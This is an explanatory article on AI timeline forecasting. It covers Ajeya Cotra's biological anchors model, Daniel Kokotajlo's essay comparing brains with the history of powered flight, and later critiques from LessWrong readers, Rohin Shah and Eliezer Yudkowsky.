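# Kokotajlo's "Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI" and the debate over AI timelines

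## How AI timelines were estimated in 2020

"Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI" is an essay that the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo posted on the internet forum LessWrong in January 2021. It is about AI timelines, which are estimates of when AI with a given level of capability will arrive. Kokotajlo argued that the brain's complexity, mystery and efficiency are almost no evidence that such AI is far off, and used the invention of the aeroplane to show why. Four months earlier, Ajeya Cotra, a senior research analyst at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, had released the most thorough public timeline up to then, announcing it on the same forum in *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020). Much of the debate around Kokotajlo's essay concerns Cotra's numbers.

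### Why people compared computers with brains

Cotra forecast when transformative AI (TAI) would arrive, meaning AI with an impact at least as great as the Industrial Revolution's. In Filan's interview *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), she described this as a tenfold speedup in growth, so that an economy that now doubles about every 25 years would double every two and a half. Open Philanthropy's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* expresses the same threshold as world output growing by 20 to 30% a year. The definition does not depend on how the software works or whether it has feelings. Open Philanthropy cared about TAI's effect on the world, and about when it would arrive, because funding decisions depended on the date. If TAI has a decent chance of arriving within 10 or 20 years, a funder should be talking to today's machine learning researchers, but if it is at least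 40 years off, Cotra told Filan, working with high school students starts to look better.

Forecasters used the brain as a reference point because it is the only working example of general intelligence. In the 1990s, writers such as Marvin Minsky and Ray Kurzweil estimated how much computation a brain performs and projected how fast computing prices would fall. They predicted that human-level AI would arrive when hardware that could match the brain's computation cost $1,000 or $10,000, which they tended to place between 2010 and 2030.

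Cotra thought this was too early, because a computer fast enough to run the brain's program is of little use until somebody finds that program. In 2022, Scott Alexander pointed out in Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* that a supercomputer in Japan could already do 1e17 FLOP per second, probably more than a brain, yet nobody had built human-level AI. (A FLOP is one arithmetic operation, and 1e17 is a 1 followed by 17 zeros.) Other people dismissed the whole approach and guessed 70 years. Cotra found this split between "any day now" and "really far away" artificial, given how little anyone knew, and set out to estimate how much computation the search for the program would take.

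### The six anchors

Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, asked when some project could first afford to train a single transformative model. She estimated the training compute, in total FLOP, that this would take with 2020 algorithms, and assumed that the requirement would fall as algorithms improved. She then compared this requirement with the compute that the biggest spender could buy in each year, which grows as chips get cheaper and budgets get larger. TAI becomes affordable in the first year that this spender can buy the required compute.

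The 2020 requirement was the hard part to estimate, because nobody had trained such a model. Cotra used biological anchors, which are quantities from biology used to guess how much compute the training would need. Her main anchors start from the brain's computing speed, which her colleague Joe Carlsmith had estimated by counting synapses, the connections between nerve cells. The brain has roughly 1e14 to 1e15 synapses, each fires about once a second, and each firing is equivalent to perhaps one to ten FLOP. That gives a central estimate of 1e15 FLOP per second, uncertain by a couple of orders of magnitude (factors of ten) in either direction. Cotra told Filan that the usual objection was that the brain is too mysterious and impressive for such a simple calculation. Carlsmith had looked for computation that the calculation might miss, and thought most of the candidates implausible.

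Cotra then raised the figure tenfold, to 1e16. Human designs tend to do worse than nature's. An eye, for example, sees more finely than a camera, is smaller and takes less energy to make. This suggested that a transformative model would need a couple of orders of magnitude more computation than the brain. But such a model would not need to do everything a brain does, so she reduced the adjustment by one order of magnitude.

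A model of that speed still has to learn. Cotra's formula for the cost of learning was

training FLOP = F × H × K·P^α

F is the 1e16 FLOP that the model performs per "subjective second", the time it needs to take in as much data as a person does in one second (three or four words for a language model). P is the number of parameters, the values adjusted during training, and K·P^α is the number of data points needed to train a model of that size. Cotra used existing neural networks to estimate P at about 3e14 and α at about 0.8. With that α, a model ten times larger needs roughly six times as many data points. Everything apart from H comes to about 1e30 FLOP, according to Astral Codex Ten.

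H is the effective horizon length, meaning how much experience it takes to tell whether a change to the model improved it. It is about a second for guessing the next word in a sentence and could be years for running a company. Cotra considered anything from one subjective second to several subjective years plausible and called H her biggest source of uncertainty. The compute needed for training rises in direct proportion to H, so this range makes the compute estimate very uncertain.

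Cotra's case for a long horizon rests on learning speed. A model that transforms the economy would have to learn unfamiliar work about as fast as people do, and the standard training algorithm is far less efficient than that. So training would have to produce a model with its own, better way of learning. Human learning evolved through selection over whole generations, and training might likewise require months or years of experience to distinguish a good learner from a slightly better one.

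However, human judges can reward a sensible first step without waiting for the outcome. OpenAI's bot for the video game Dota became very strong with a horizon of about two minutes, although a typical game lasts about twenty. Several researchers also told Cotra that simply predicting what comes next might account for most of the training computation. She left the question open and split the range of horizons into three bands, each spanning a factor of a thousand, which is why neural networks take up half of her table.

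| Anchor | What sets the training compute | Median with 2020 algorithms (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | One brain's computation from birth to age 32, adjusted upwards | 1e28 | 5% |
| Short-horizon neural network | A roughly brain-sized model that gets useful feedback within seconds or minutes | 1e31 | 20% |
| Medium-horizon neural network | The same model, with feedback after hours or days | 3e34 | 30% |
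| Long-horizon neural network | The same model, with feedback after months or years | 1e38 | 15% |
| Genome | A model as fast as the others, with only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes, and feedback after years | 3e33 | 10% |
| Evolution | The computation in all animal nervous systems since the first neurons | 1e41 | 10% |

Each weight is Cotra's probability that the cheapest workable training run falls where that anchor puts it. The missing 10% covers the chance that even evolution's total would fall short. The weights are judgements, and she presented them that way. (Secondary accounts vary: Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors*, a visual guide to the report, has the short- and long-horizon weights the other way round.)

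For the evolution row, Cotra multiplied the roughly 1e16 seconds since the first neurons by 1e25 FLOP per second. The second figure assumes that the average ancestor was about as intelligent as a nematode worm and that 1e21 ancestors were alive at any time. The genome row uses the 750 megabytes of information in human DNA. Cotra doubted that researchers could soon design anything so compact, and found the number more useful as a hint about how much of a model's training needs slow feedback.

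### The lifetime anchor

The lowest anchor is the one that matters most for Kokotajlo's essay, and the arithmetic behind it is short. Suppose a person takes about a billion seconds, or 32 years, to get from birth to peak productivity. Then

1e15 FLOP per second × 1e9 seconds = 1e24 FLOP

OpenAI trained GPT-3, its 2020 language model, with roughly 3e23 FLOP, about a third of the estimated 1e24 FLOP that a human brain performs during an upbringing. At the price Cotra used for 2020, $1 per 1e17 FLOP, 1e24 FLOP would have cost around $10 million. Kokotajlo uses the term "human-brain-human-lifetime (HBHL) milestone" for the point at which somebody can train a neural network as large as a human brain for as long as a human lifetime. By this estimate, the largest training runs of 2020 were already close to that milestone.

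Cotra did not believe that 1e24 FLOP would be enough. Existing models needed far more experience than people. GPT-3 had been trained on about a hundred human lifetimes' worth of text, and AlphaStar, DeepMind's system for playing the game StarCraft, had played for 10,000 lifetimes, yet neither was close to transformative. Babies may also be born with a rough grasp of things like faces, objects and language, which a model would have to learn from scratch or its designers would have to build in by trial and error.

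Cotra also had an argument from engineering. An informal survey by the AI researcher Paul Christiano had compared artefacts with their natural counterparts and found them one to three orders of magnitude worse in energy use, but three to five orders worse in manufacturing cost. Cotra thought a lifetime of learning was more like making a brain than running one. She moved the anchor up, "somewhat arbitrarily" in her words, by three orders of magnitude to 1e27.

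Cotra made the last adjustment, which brought the estimate to 1e28 FLOP, on economic grounds. She reasoned that if a training run the size of AlphaStar's (about 1e23 FLOP, for about $1 million) could produce TAI, some company would surely have done it already. She therefore ruled out amounts of compute below 1e23 FLOP and gave less probability to those between 1e23 and 1e27. This removed about 30% of the lifetime anchor's probability and raised the median of the rest tenfold.

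Much the same reasoning explains the 5% weight. Even after the adjustment, the anchor implied a large chance that $30 million to $1 billion would have paid for a transformative model in 2020. Plenty of firms had that much money, but none had built one, and AI was adding far less to the economy than one would expect if such a model were close. This is decent evidence against the anchor, though it assumes that the firms would have known what to train, and Cotra granted that markets are not always efficient. She thought the anchor could still prove right in two ways, both unlikely. A model much smaller than the brain might be enough, if trained with feedback every few seconds, or researchers might find within a few years how to make a large model learn from vastly less data.

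### From compute to a date

Cotra needed three trends to turn FLOP into years. The first was algorithmic progress, the yearly fall in the compute needed to reach a fixed level of AI performance. Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI had found that the compute needed to match one well-known image recognition system fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, halving about every 16 months. Cotra assumed slower progress for a transformative model because researchers cannot practise on one repeatedly, as they can with image recognition. She assumed the compute requirement would halve every two years for the medium-horizon, long-horizon and evolution anchors, every three years for the short-horizon and genome anchors, and every three and a half years for the lifetime anchor. She also capped the total improvement by 2100 at levels ranging from 100-fold to 100,000-fold, with the highest cap for the evolution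 anchor.

Cotra assumed that the price of compute would halve every two and a half years, slightly faster than it had recently, until it had fallen by about six orders of magnitude. She also assumed that spending on the largest training run would reach $1 billion in 2025 and then double every two years, up to 1% of the largest economy's GDP. She based this limit on comparisons with the Manhattan Project and similar efforts. Compute grew faster than she assumed, as Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* reports.

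Under the short-horizon anchor, the training run would have required 1e31 FLOP in 2020, at a cost of $100 trillion. By 2035, the requirement would have halved five times, to about 3e29 FLOP. The price of compute would have halved six times, so the largest budget, by then $32 billion, would buy about 2e29 FLOP. The budget would be large enough within the following year, or somewhat later if the trends flatten as they near their ceilings, as Cotra assumed. The medium-horizon anchor would still require almost a thousand times as much compute as the largest training run of 2035.

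Cotra did this for whole probability distributions and took a weighted average of the results. Epoch AI reports the outcome as about an 8% chance of TAI before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100. The median was 2052. She suspected that the model overstated the chances of an early arrival, because of obstacles such as regulation, and understated the chances of a late one, because researchers would have found other routes by then. She assumed the two errors cancelled out and rounded the median to 2050. In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) recalled that this was also close to her overall view at the time, with a roughly 15% chance of TAI by 2036.

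Dates estimated this way are uncertain, since the anchors' medians alone span thirteen orders of magnitude. Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy defended the method in Cold Takes' *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, whose title summarises his argument. Cotra thought a reasonable person could get a median as early as 2040 or as late as 2080, and she published her spreadsheet so that readers could enter their own numbers. In it, Alexander gave the lifetime anchor a 20% weight, dropped the genome anchor, and assumed faster algorithmic progress, more expensive chips and smaller budgets. These changes moved the median only to about 2065.

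Kokotajlo also went through the spreadsheet while at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that works to prevent suffering on a vast scale. He later recalled changing each parameter he disagreed with and getting a median of about 2030.

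## The argument of January 2021: birds, engines and brains

Cotra gave the lifetime anchor a weight of only 5%, for reasons to do with data and markets. Other people thought advanced AI was far off for the simpler reason that brains do many things neural networks do not, and nobody knows how most of those things work. Kokotajlo argued in *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI* that this is almost no evidence that advanced AI is far off.

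### Shorty and Longs

The essay opens with an invented dialogue between Shorty, who expects TAI soon, and Longs, who does not. They have the same argument twice, once about brains in the present and once about birds in the late 1800s. Kokotajlo printed the two versions in parallel columns that match almost line for line.

| | Brains | Birds |
|---|---|---|
| Shorty's starting point | Brains are giant neural networks, so giant artificial networks should be able to match them | Birds are winged creatures that paddle through the air, so winged machines that do the same should fly |
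| Longs on the differences | Brains seem to learn by a different rule, may compute with more than their wiring, and can grow new cells | Birds flap, may depend on how air moves between their feathers, and can grow new ones |
| Shorty's key variables | Network size and training time | Engine power and engine weight |
| Shorty's forecast | Human-level AI within a few years of the HBHL milestone | A flying machine within a few years of engines matching bird muscle |
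| Longs on what nobody understands | How brains learn from so little data | How birds soar without flapping, and how they steer |

A friend of Kokotajlo's raised the list of differences between brains and neural networks as an objection to an early draft. Kokotajlo copied it word for word and then rewrote it as an objection to aeroplanes.

Longs also thinks that most of the work lies in what Shorty calls "details to work out". Evolution took billions of generations of billions of individuals to produce birds, and as many to produce people. Engineers might likewise have to breed populations of flying machines, or of brain-sized networks that each train for a lifetime. In that case, the date when engines match bird muscle, or when somebody can afford one brain-sized training run, would be of little use to a forecaster.

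Kokotajlo wrote the bird column to match the other column, so their resemblance is no evidence that brains are like birds. But the dialogue does show that a person could have raised every one of these objections to flying machines shortly before somebody built one.

### The graph of engine power

As evidence that Shorty would have been right about flight, Kokotajlo presents a graph of the power-to-weight ratio of engines by date, with a bar marking the ratio for bird muscle. The engines reach the bar at about the time of the first aeroplanes.

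He started writing before he had any of these data, on a hunch that power-to-weight ratio was the key variable and that flight must have come soon after engines matched birds on it. Halfway through the first draft he looked up the engine of the Wright brothers' 1903 Flyer and found that its ratio was close to that of bird muscle. During the second draft he hired a research assistant, Amogh Nanjajjar, to collect figures for other engines, and they showed the rising trend he expected. He counted these as two successful predictions for Shorty. Both concerned only the engines, since he already knew when flight began, but the hunch could still have failed, for instance if engines had passed bird muscle fifty years before anybody flew.

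A friend who had read a book on the subject had instead told Kokotajlo that the Wrights won because they studied birds and experimented quickly. Kokotajlo concluded from the graph that insight and experiment determined who invented flight, but not which decade it was invented in.

Kokotajlo listed the weaknesses of the data in an appendix. Nanjajjar searched mainly for engines from before 1910 and could not find the power or weight of many of them. Kokotajlo still thought the sample was representative, because the sources would probably have mentioned any engine that was far ahead of its time. For most of the steam engines, Nanjajjar had only the weight of the whole locomotive. Kokotajlo guessed that the engine made up half of it, which would make the true power-to-weight ratios about twice as high, although the two best steam engines needed no correction. The bar for bird muscle comes from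 a single species. Kokotajlo thought the graph would look much the same if the average bird were twice or half as strong for its weight. That seems fair for a long trend, but his conclusion is about decades, and an error of that size could shift the date of parity by some years.

He also looked up the power of human muscle, which at its peak is about a tenth that of bird muscle of the same weight. The first aeroplane engines may therefore have been the first engines much better than a person pedalling.

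### Why the brain would look complicated either way

Kokotajlo's explanation of the flight case rests on two general claims. The first is that more of a key variable makes it easier to find a design that works. Extra compute can help researchers by letting them search through more designs, but Kokotajlo thought it helps more by letting less clever designs work. If engines had become a hundred times more powerful for their weight, people would eventually have flown without the Wrights' insights, in some crude and wasteful machine, though the helicopter he sketched as an example would not have been stable.

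For neural networks, he imagined that building human-level AI with the compute of the HBHL milestone proves very hard. Researchers could then try again with ten times the parameters and ten times the training time, and repeat that if necessary. Each step multiplies training compute by about a hundred, so two steps would raise it from 1e24 FLOP, the compute of a human upbringing, to 1e28, the median of Cotra's adjusted lifetime anchor.

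Kokotajlo claimed that with more power to spare, a larger share of the possible designs will work, which makes a working one easier to find. He did not claim that enlarging a failed design makes it work. Leonardo da Vinci's flying machine, for example, would not have flown with a better engine. Kokotajlo also argued that AI could be transformative without matching people in every respect, since very powerful research tools might be enough.

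The other claim is that evolution produces complicated, efficient and puzzling designs even where a simple and wasteful one would serve human purposes. Suppose that TAI needed only a simple network ten times the size of a brain, trained for ten times as long. In that world, Kokotajlo wrote, "my brain would still look the way it does". He gave five reasons:

1. Evolved creatures usually puzzle us, even when simple machines can do the same job. Before the Wrights, people watched buzzards glide without moving their wings and did not realise that air moves up and down. Engineers still lack a full theory of flapping flight.
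2. A brain ten times larger would use ten times the energy, make its owner less mobile and have trouble getting through the birth canal. Specialised parts that achieve the same in less space are a better deal.
3. Evolution cannot easily give an animal ten times as much experience to learn from, because an animal with a childhood ten times as long would probably be eaten first. Inborn instincts save time.
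4. Clever refinements cost evolution almost nothing, since millions of animals are living and dying over millions of generations anyway.
5. An animal with a blank but capable brain might not bother to reproduce. Much of the brain's complexity may be there to point its abilities at reproduction, and may add nothing to the abilities themselves.

The conclusion follows from Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a belief on new evidence:

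odds that TAI is near, given a complicated brain = earlier odds × P(complicated brain if TAI is near) / P(complicated brain if TAI is far)

If the brain would look complicated whether TAI is near or far off, the fraction is close to one and the odds barely change. Suppose, for illustration, that a complicated brain is certain if TAI is far off and 90% likely if it is near. Someone who began at 50% for "near" should drop to about 47%. This is why Kokotajlo wrote of "almost zero" evidence rather than none. The five reasons differ in strength. The disadvantages of a large brain and a long childhood are clear, but the idea that most of the complexity serves to direct behaviour is a guess, and he presented it as one.

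### The property-X argument

Kokotajlo thought that many arguments for long timelines share a single pattern:

1. The brain has some property X, which seems important to how it works.
2. Nobody knows how to make AI with property X.
3. Evolution took a long time to give brains property X.
4. Therefore, TAI is probably not near.

The premises can be true of a dozen different properties and still not give the conclusion much support, because people could list the same dozen in a world where TAI was five years away. To make the argument work, its supporters also have to show that TAI probably requires X, and that researchers will not work out X fairly soon after they have enough of the key variables, size and training time.

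Flight provides examples of both kinds of failure. Aeroplanes did not need a bird's energy efficiency, or its ability to soar, flap or take off from rough ground. They did need a way to steer and balance, which birds had and early machines lacked, but inventors found one soon after they had light engines. Kokotajlo expected AI researchers to be able to find a missing property in three ways: by searching for it far more efficiently than evolution did, by making the problem easier with larger models and more training, and by using their own ingenuity, with hints from biology.

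The condition about timing is hard to meet. At the end of the essay, Kokotajlo asked for reasons to think that X will stay out of reach even when training runs exceed the HBHL milestone by several orders of magnitude. Few people who point to some feature of the brain have such an argument ready.

### Data efficiency as a worked example

Kokotajlo applied the two conditions to data efficiency, meaning how little experience a learner needs to reach a given level of skill. He considered it one of the better candidates for X.

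In the bad version of the argument, TAI is not near because people learn from far less data than AI systems do. Data efficiency is said to be clearly important because a person who learned as slowly as an AI system would be severely disabled. Kokotajlo answered that a bird with the energy efficiency of an aeroplane would be disabled too, and would probably soon die, yet aeroplanes work fine.

He then built a good version of the argument, drawing on Cotra. Its first claim is that AI must learn quickly to transform the world. AI that learns slowly can still do jobs for which there is plenty of data, such as driving lorries or answering calls, but these would not be transformative. The jobs that might be include managing a company, leading an army and designing new chips. A slow learner would make many expensive mistakes in these jobs, and the world would have changed by the time it had enough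 experience.

The good version also includes reasons to expect the problem to last for decades. Researchers have already worked on it for that long without success. Larger networks do learn from less data, but if the trend continues, they will still be worse than people after growing by a few orders of magnitude. Using compute to search for a better learning method might take something close to evolution's effort. And nothing suggests that a learner must be as big as a brain to be efficient, so if researchers still cannot make small networks learn efficiently, there is little reason to expect another decade with large ones to change much.

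Kokotajlo called this a good argument but did not accept it. He had made up its factual claims because they would persuade him if true. He had not checked them, and some seemed false to him. He also suspected that in 1895 somebody could have argued just as plausibly that flying machines would need a bird's energy efficiency, or that flight control would take many decades to solve. Both arguments would have been wrong, because planes did not need that efficiency and control was easier to solve than the second argument claimed.

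The comparison with 1895 is a reason to be cautious about plausible arguments in general, but it cannot show which claim about data efficiency is wrong. Like the rest of the essay, it relies on a single case, the history of flight, so much of the argument depends on whether Kokotajlo got that history right.

### Testing the history of flight

Engineers at the time thought engines had improved enormously. The engineer Octave Chanute, introducing Wilbur Wright's 1901 lecture *Some Aeronautical Experiments*, said that over the previous fifteen years builders had got steam motors down to 10 pounds per horsepower and gas engines down to between 12.5 and 15. He thought stability was the important problem left. Wilbur agreed that people could already make engines light enough. Hobbs's *The Wright Brothers' Engines and Their Design* quotes Wilbur telling the same audience that several builders had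 working motors at 9 pounds per horsepower.

Hobbs, an aircraft engine designer, gives the Wrights' 1903 engine about 12 horsepower and a weight of between 140 and 180 pounds. Their rival Samuel Langley, the head of the Smithsonian Institution, had a much better engine, which his assistant Charles Manly had rebuilt from one by Stephen Balzer. According to AviationPros' *Past Contact! Mechanics in Aviation History*, an experimental version from September 1900 or earlier produced 18.5 horsepower and weighed 108 pounds, though it ran for only a few minutes and was cooled with wet cloths. McCutcheon (2022), in *Selected Early Engines*, gives 52.4 horsepower and 207.5 pounds for the finished engine of 1903.

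| Engine | Pounds per horsepower | Watts per kilogram |
|---|---|---|
| What the Wrights asked engine makers for, 1902 | 25 | 66 |
| Wright engine, 1903 | 12–15 | 110–140 |
| Gas engines, as Chanute described them in 1901 | 12.5–15 | 110–130 |
| Light steam motors, as Chanute described them in 1901 | 10 | 160 |
| Manly's experimental engine, 1900 | 5.8 | 280 |
| Manly-Balzer engine, 1903 | 4.0 | 415 |

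Google Arts & Culture credits the Manly-Balzer engine with a better figure, 2.4 pounds per horsepower, perhaps because people weighed different parts. By either figure, its power-to-weight ratio was at least about three times the Wright engine's, and no engine in the world beat it until 1906.

Langley's full-sized Aerodrome nevertheless crashed on both attempts in 1903, the second nine days before the Wrights flew. He had simply scaled up his successful models. According to *Langley Aerodrome A*, which reproduces text from the National Air and Space Museum, their aerodynamics, structure and controls did not suit a machine large enough to carry a person. Monash University likewise faults him for spending too much time on propulsion and too little on the stresses a larger craft would have to bear.

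In the 1890s Hiram Maxim built a large flying machine with a twin-cylinder steam plant, and Clément Ader built a steam-powered machine for the French government. Wright and Wright report in *The Early History of the Airplane* that Maxim gave up after spending $100,000 and that Ader's machine was a failure. Chanute's figure of 10 pounds per horsepower is for the period's light steam motors in general, but if Maxim's and Ader's engines came close to it, they had about as much power for their weight as the engine that flew in 1903.

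So engine power did not separate the Wrights from their rivals. Hobbs writes that they had correctly identified control as the basic problem, and they put off the engine until they had learned to glide. After finding that the published tables were wrong, they built their own apparatus to measure the lift of nearly 50 wing shapes. Their propellers turned 66% of the engine's power into useful work, about a third more than Maxim or Langley managed. With propellers like Maxim's, they would have needed 16 horsepower for the thrust they got from 12. This half of Kokotajlo's conclusion, that insight decided who flew first, is well supported.

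It is harder to say whether insight also affected the decade. Several facts favour Kokotajlo. Chanute thought that engines had been much too heavy fifteen years earlier. If the Wright engine roughly equalled bird muscle, Manly's engine had about twice that power-to-weight ratio in 1900, and a person flew three years later, which fits Shorty's forecast of a few years for the details. Extra power also made the Wrights' task easier, as Kokotajlo's general claim would suggest. Their engine was stronger than they had planned, and they used the surplus to carry 150 pounds of reinforcement for the wings and other parts. Other people soon followed. Alberto Santos-Dumont flew in Paris in 1906, and by 1909 several French and American builders had working aeroplanes, although they were not wholly independent, since Chanute had described the Wrights' gliders to French enthusiasts in 1903.

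The main evidence on the other side is the engine that the Wrights originally wanted. They calculated that an 8-horsepower engine weighing 200 pounds would carry a machine of about 600 pounds. That engine would have had roughly half the power-to-weight ratio of the one they ended up with, and engines that good probably existed well before 1903. Langley's unpiloted steam model, which flew about half a mile in May 1896, had one horsepower and weighed 30 pounds in total, according to the Cradle of Aviation Museum's *Langley Aerodrome #5*, so its engine must have weighed less than 30 pounds per horsepower. That engine was tiny, and a larger one might not have been as light for its power. But somebody with the Wrights' knowledge of wings, propellers and control might have flown in the 1890s.

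Light engines therefore seem to have fixed the date of the first powered flight to within perhaps ten or fifteen years, and insight determined when in that period it happened. Kokotajlo's version is a little too strong, because a difference of a few years can move the date into another decade. It is right about the longer run, since better wings could not have made up for the engines of 1850.

### A strong claim and a weak one

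Kokotajlo drew two conclusions and was much more confident in one than the other. The negative conclusion is that property-X arguments are bogus unless their supporters can meet both conditions. This hardly depends on engines, because it follows from the reasons evolution would make a complicated brain in any case. It would still hold if the Wrights had flown twenty years later.

The positive conclusion, that the HBHL milestone is a reasonable anchor for forecasts, relies on flight as a precedent. Kokotajlo called this weak evidence, since flight is only one technology and he picked it because it fitted. He wanted somebody to investigate other attempts to build something with an obvious counterpart in nature, and said that if flight proved typical, it would be strong evidence for short timelines. He also left open how to measure a network's "size" and "training time", and accepted that the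 milestone might be further away than it looked.

A reader can accept the negative conclusion and still expect transformative AI to arrive late. Cotra, for example, did not base her low weight for the lifetime anchor on the brain's mysteriousness, and the essay does not weaken her economic argument.

The remaining dispute was over how much "special sauce" TAI needs, Kokotajlo's term for the insights and design details required beyond size and training time. He thought this was the biggest source of uncertainty about timelines. Shorty expects so little to be needed that researchers will find it within a few years of having the key variables. Longs expects enough to make the HBHL milestone irrelevant, and a more extreme view is that TAI needs as much as evolution put into the brain. Kokotajlo compared the amount of special sauce to Cotra's estimate of the compute that TAI would require with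 2020 algorithms, and left his own probabilities for later posts.

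## Objections, replies and the LessWrong Review, 2021 to 2023

Kokotajlo had asked for other cases in which people tried to build something that nature already had. Readers suggested some in the essay's comments, and most of these supported the opposite conclusion from the flight example.

### Whether flight was a typical case

A LessWrong user called Bucky rewrote the dialogue for nuclear fusion. In this version, Longs points out that stars are the only known example of sustained fusion, and predicts that doing it in anything smaller will bring problems nobody can foresee. Shorty answers that the key variables are temperature, pressure and control of the plasma, the hot gas in which fusion happens. Shorty thinks a tokamak, which uses magnets to hold the plasma in a ring, should work, and that if the plasma escapes, engineers just need better magnets. By 2021 physicists had been building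 tokamaks for about sixty years and none had supplied electricity, even though Shorty's argument for fusion sounds as sensible as the one for aeroplanes, which was right.

Another user, Veedrac, suggested self-replicating nanorobots. Bacteria show that microscopic machines can copy themselves, but it is hard to name a quantity that engineers could increase until such machines became easy to build.

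Both examples count against Kokotajlo's positive conclusion, that the HBHL milestone is a reasonable anchor, but they do little to weaken his negative one. Stars are not products of evolution, and the complexity of a bacterium would be a poor guide to the difficulty of building nanorobots even if that proved very difficult. Kokotajlo had also called flight weak evidence from the start, so he had little to retract. Still, a fair survey of such cases could clearly either support or weaken his positive conclusion.

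Bucky also objected that placing AI in its Wright brothers' era assumes we already know the key variables. Another reader made a similar point, that Leonardo da Vinci could have argued much as Shorty does, four centuries too early. The engine data partly address this objection, because Leonardo had only human muscle, which is far weaker than a bird's, and comparing power-to-weight ratios would have shown that it was too early. But that comparison helps only someone who has already picked the right variable. In 2021 there was good evidence that larger neural networks performed better, but it did not show that size and training time were all they lacked.

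Daniel Eth thought the analogy made intelligence look easier than it is. Flight evolved separately in birds, bats, insects and pterosaurs, which suggests there are many ways to fly, while only one species has evolved human-level intelligence. This is a reason to expect that intelligence requires more special sauce than flight. The strength of this reason is hard to judge, because the first species to build a technological civilisation may leave no time for a second one to evolve.

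One sceptic listed signs we should see if TAI were near: more people working on general AI, more companies betting on it, a greater variety of designs, and robots moving about on their own. This kind of argument passes Kokotajlo's test because these signs would probably differ depending on whether TAI is near or far off. It resembles Cotra's point that firms with enough money had not yet built a transformative model.

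Other readers disputed a claim that Kokotajlo had made up for his example of a good property-X argument, that it would be decades before AI could learn from as little data as people do. One said that methods outside deep learning, such as probabilistic programming, already did. Another later pointed to EfficientZero, a 2021 system that learned Atari games from about two hours of play, and was surprised at how simple the improvements behind it were. But the example argument was about jobs like running a company, which a system that learns Atari games quickly may still be slow to learn.

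### Shah's agreement and his later dates

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, summarised the essay in his *Alignment Newsletter*. He accepted its argument, writing that people often solve problems differently from evolution and so may never need property X. But he saw no conflict between the argument and Cotra's report, and his own timelines were longer than Kokotajlo's.

Shah and Kokotajlo compared their results from Cotra's model with all the weight on the short-horizon anchor. Shah's median was 2041 and Kokotajlo's was 2031. Since they used the same anchor, the ten-year gap must have come from their other settings, such as spending, chip prices and algorithmic progress, which Kokotajlo's essay does not address.

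"Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI" does bear on the choice of anchor, through the idea of special sauce. One reader could not see why Kokotajlo had compared special sauce to Cotra's estimate of the compute that TAI would need with 2020 algorithms. The two are related because compute can make up for missing insights. If researchers in 2020 were missing only a few insights, TAI would have required less compute.

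### The comment of 27 January

Kokotajlo set out his disagreement with Cotra's weights in a comment on 27 January 2021. He treated the evolution anchor, 1e41 FLOP, as an upper bound on what TAI would need. The largest training runs of the time were near 1e24, which left 17 orders of magnitude. Somebody with no idea where in that range the requirement lay could spread their probability evenly:

100% ÷ 17 ≈ 6% for each order of magnitude

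The first four orders of magnitude, from 1e24 to 1e28, then get about 24% in total. Cotra had given only 5% to the entire lifetime anchor, which has an adjusted median of 1e28.

Combined with Cotra's own trends, this even spread puts TAI much earlier than her model did. In 2030 her biggest spender would have nearly $6 billion, enough to buy about 9e27 FLOP. If algorithms had become ten times more efficient by then, this would be worth about 9e28 FLOP with 2020 algorithms, roughly five orders of magnitude above 1e24. The even spread therefore gives about a 30% chance of TAI by 2030, compared with 8% in Cotra's model. It reaches 50% at about 3e32 FLOP, which the biggest spender could afford in the late 2030s, more than a decade before Cotra's median. Kokotajlo's own median of about 2030 was earlier still, so he needed either faster trends or further reasons to favour the low end of the range.

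Veedrac objected to spreading the probability evenly across orders of magnitude of compute. An even spread assumes that TAI is as likely to need between 1e24 and 1e25 FLOP as between 1e34 and 1e35, which is a substantive claim, not a neutral default. The forecast also depends on the starting point. When the largest training runs used 1e14 FLOP, the same method would have given 37% to the next ten orders of magnitude, none of which turned out to be enough. This shows that the method always puts a fair amount of probability just ahead of whatever people have already tried, though giving 37% to something that didn't happen isn't a serious forecasting error.

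The upper bound is also open to question. Cotra reserved 10% for the possibility that even evolution's total computation would not be enough, and *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* collects criticisms of the 1e41 figure and gives an alternative estimate based on thermodynamics. Subtracting Cotra's 10% would lower each order of magnitude's share of the probability only from about 6% to 5%.

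Kokotajlo also complained that Cotra put 75% on the higher anchors. Her weights for the medium-horizon, long-horizon, genome and evolution anchors are 30%, 15%, 10% and 10%, which come to 65%. He seems to have added the 10% that she did not assign to any anchor, which he described later in 2021 as her probability that no amount of compute would be enough with 2020's ideas. Including it is reasonable if the question is how much probability she put on TAI being very expensive.

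### Yudkowsky's attack on biological timelines

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had been writing about advanced AI since the 1990s, rejected the whole debate over weights in December 2021, arguing in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* that nobody can use biology to date the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI) (Yudkowsky, 2021). The essay is a series of invented conversations with forecasters, starting with the roboticist Hans Moravec in 1988. Moravec had estimated from studying the retina that the brain performs 1e13 operations per second. He expected supercomputers to match this by about 2010, and strong AI to arrive at around the same time. Supercomputers reached that speed in 2008, but strong AI did not follow.

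Yudkowsky argued that the date of AGI depends on how much computing power people have, how much they know about building minds, and how much computing power AGI requires at each level of knowledge. In his view, forecasters can graph the available computing power but know almost nothing about how much AGI requires. The brain shows only how much evolution needed, and evolution's methods are very unlike an engineer's. He added that if comparing a computer's computation with the brain's were valid, comparing their energy use should be too, yet nobody expects AGI to arrive when computers can draw 20 watts, as a brain does.

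Yudkowsky's imaginary Moravec argues, much as Shorty does, that evolution is stupid, so once people have as much computation as evolution needed, they should not find it very hard to work out how to arrange it. Yudkowsky replies that supercomputers should then already have been better at matching the vision and agility of spiders. This is a sharper test than most in the LessWrong comments, because it applies Shorty's rule to a brain that computers had long exceeded in computing power.

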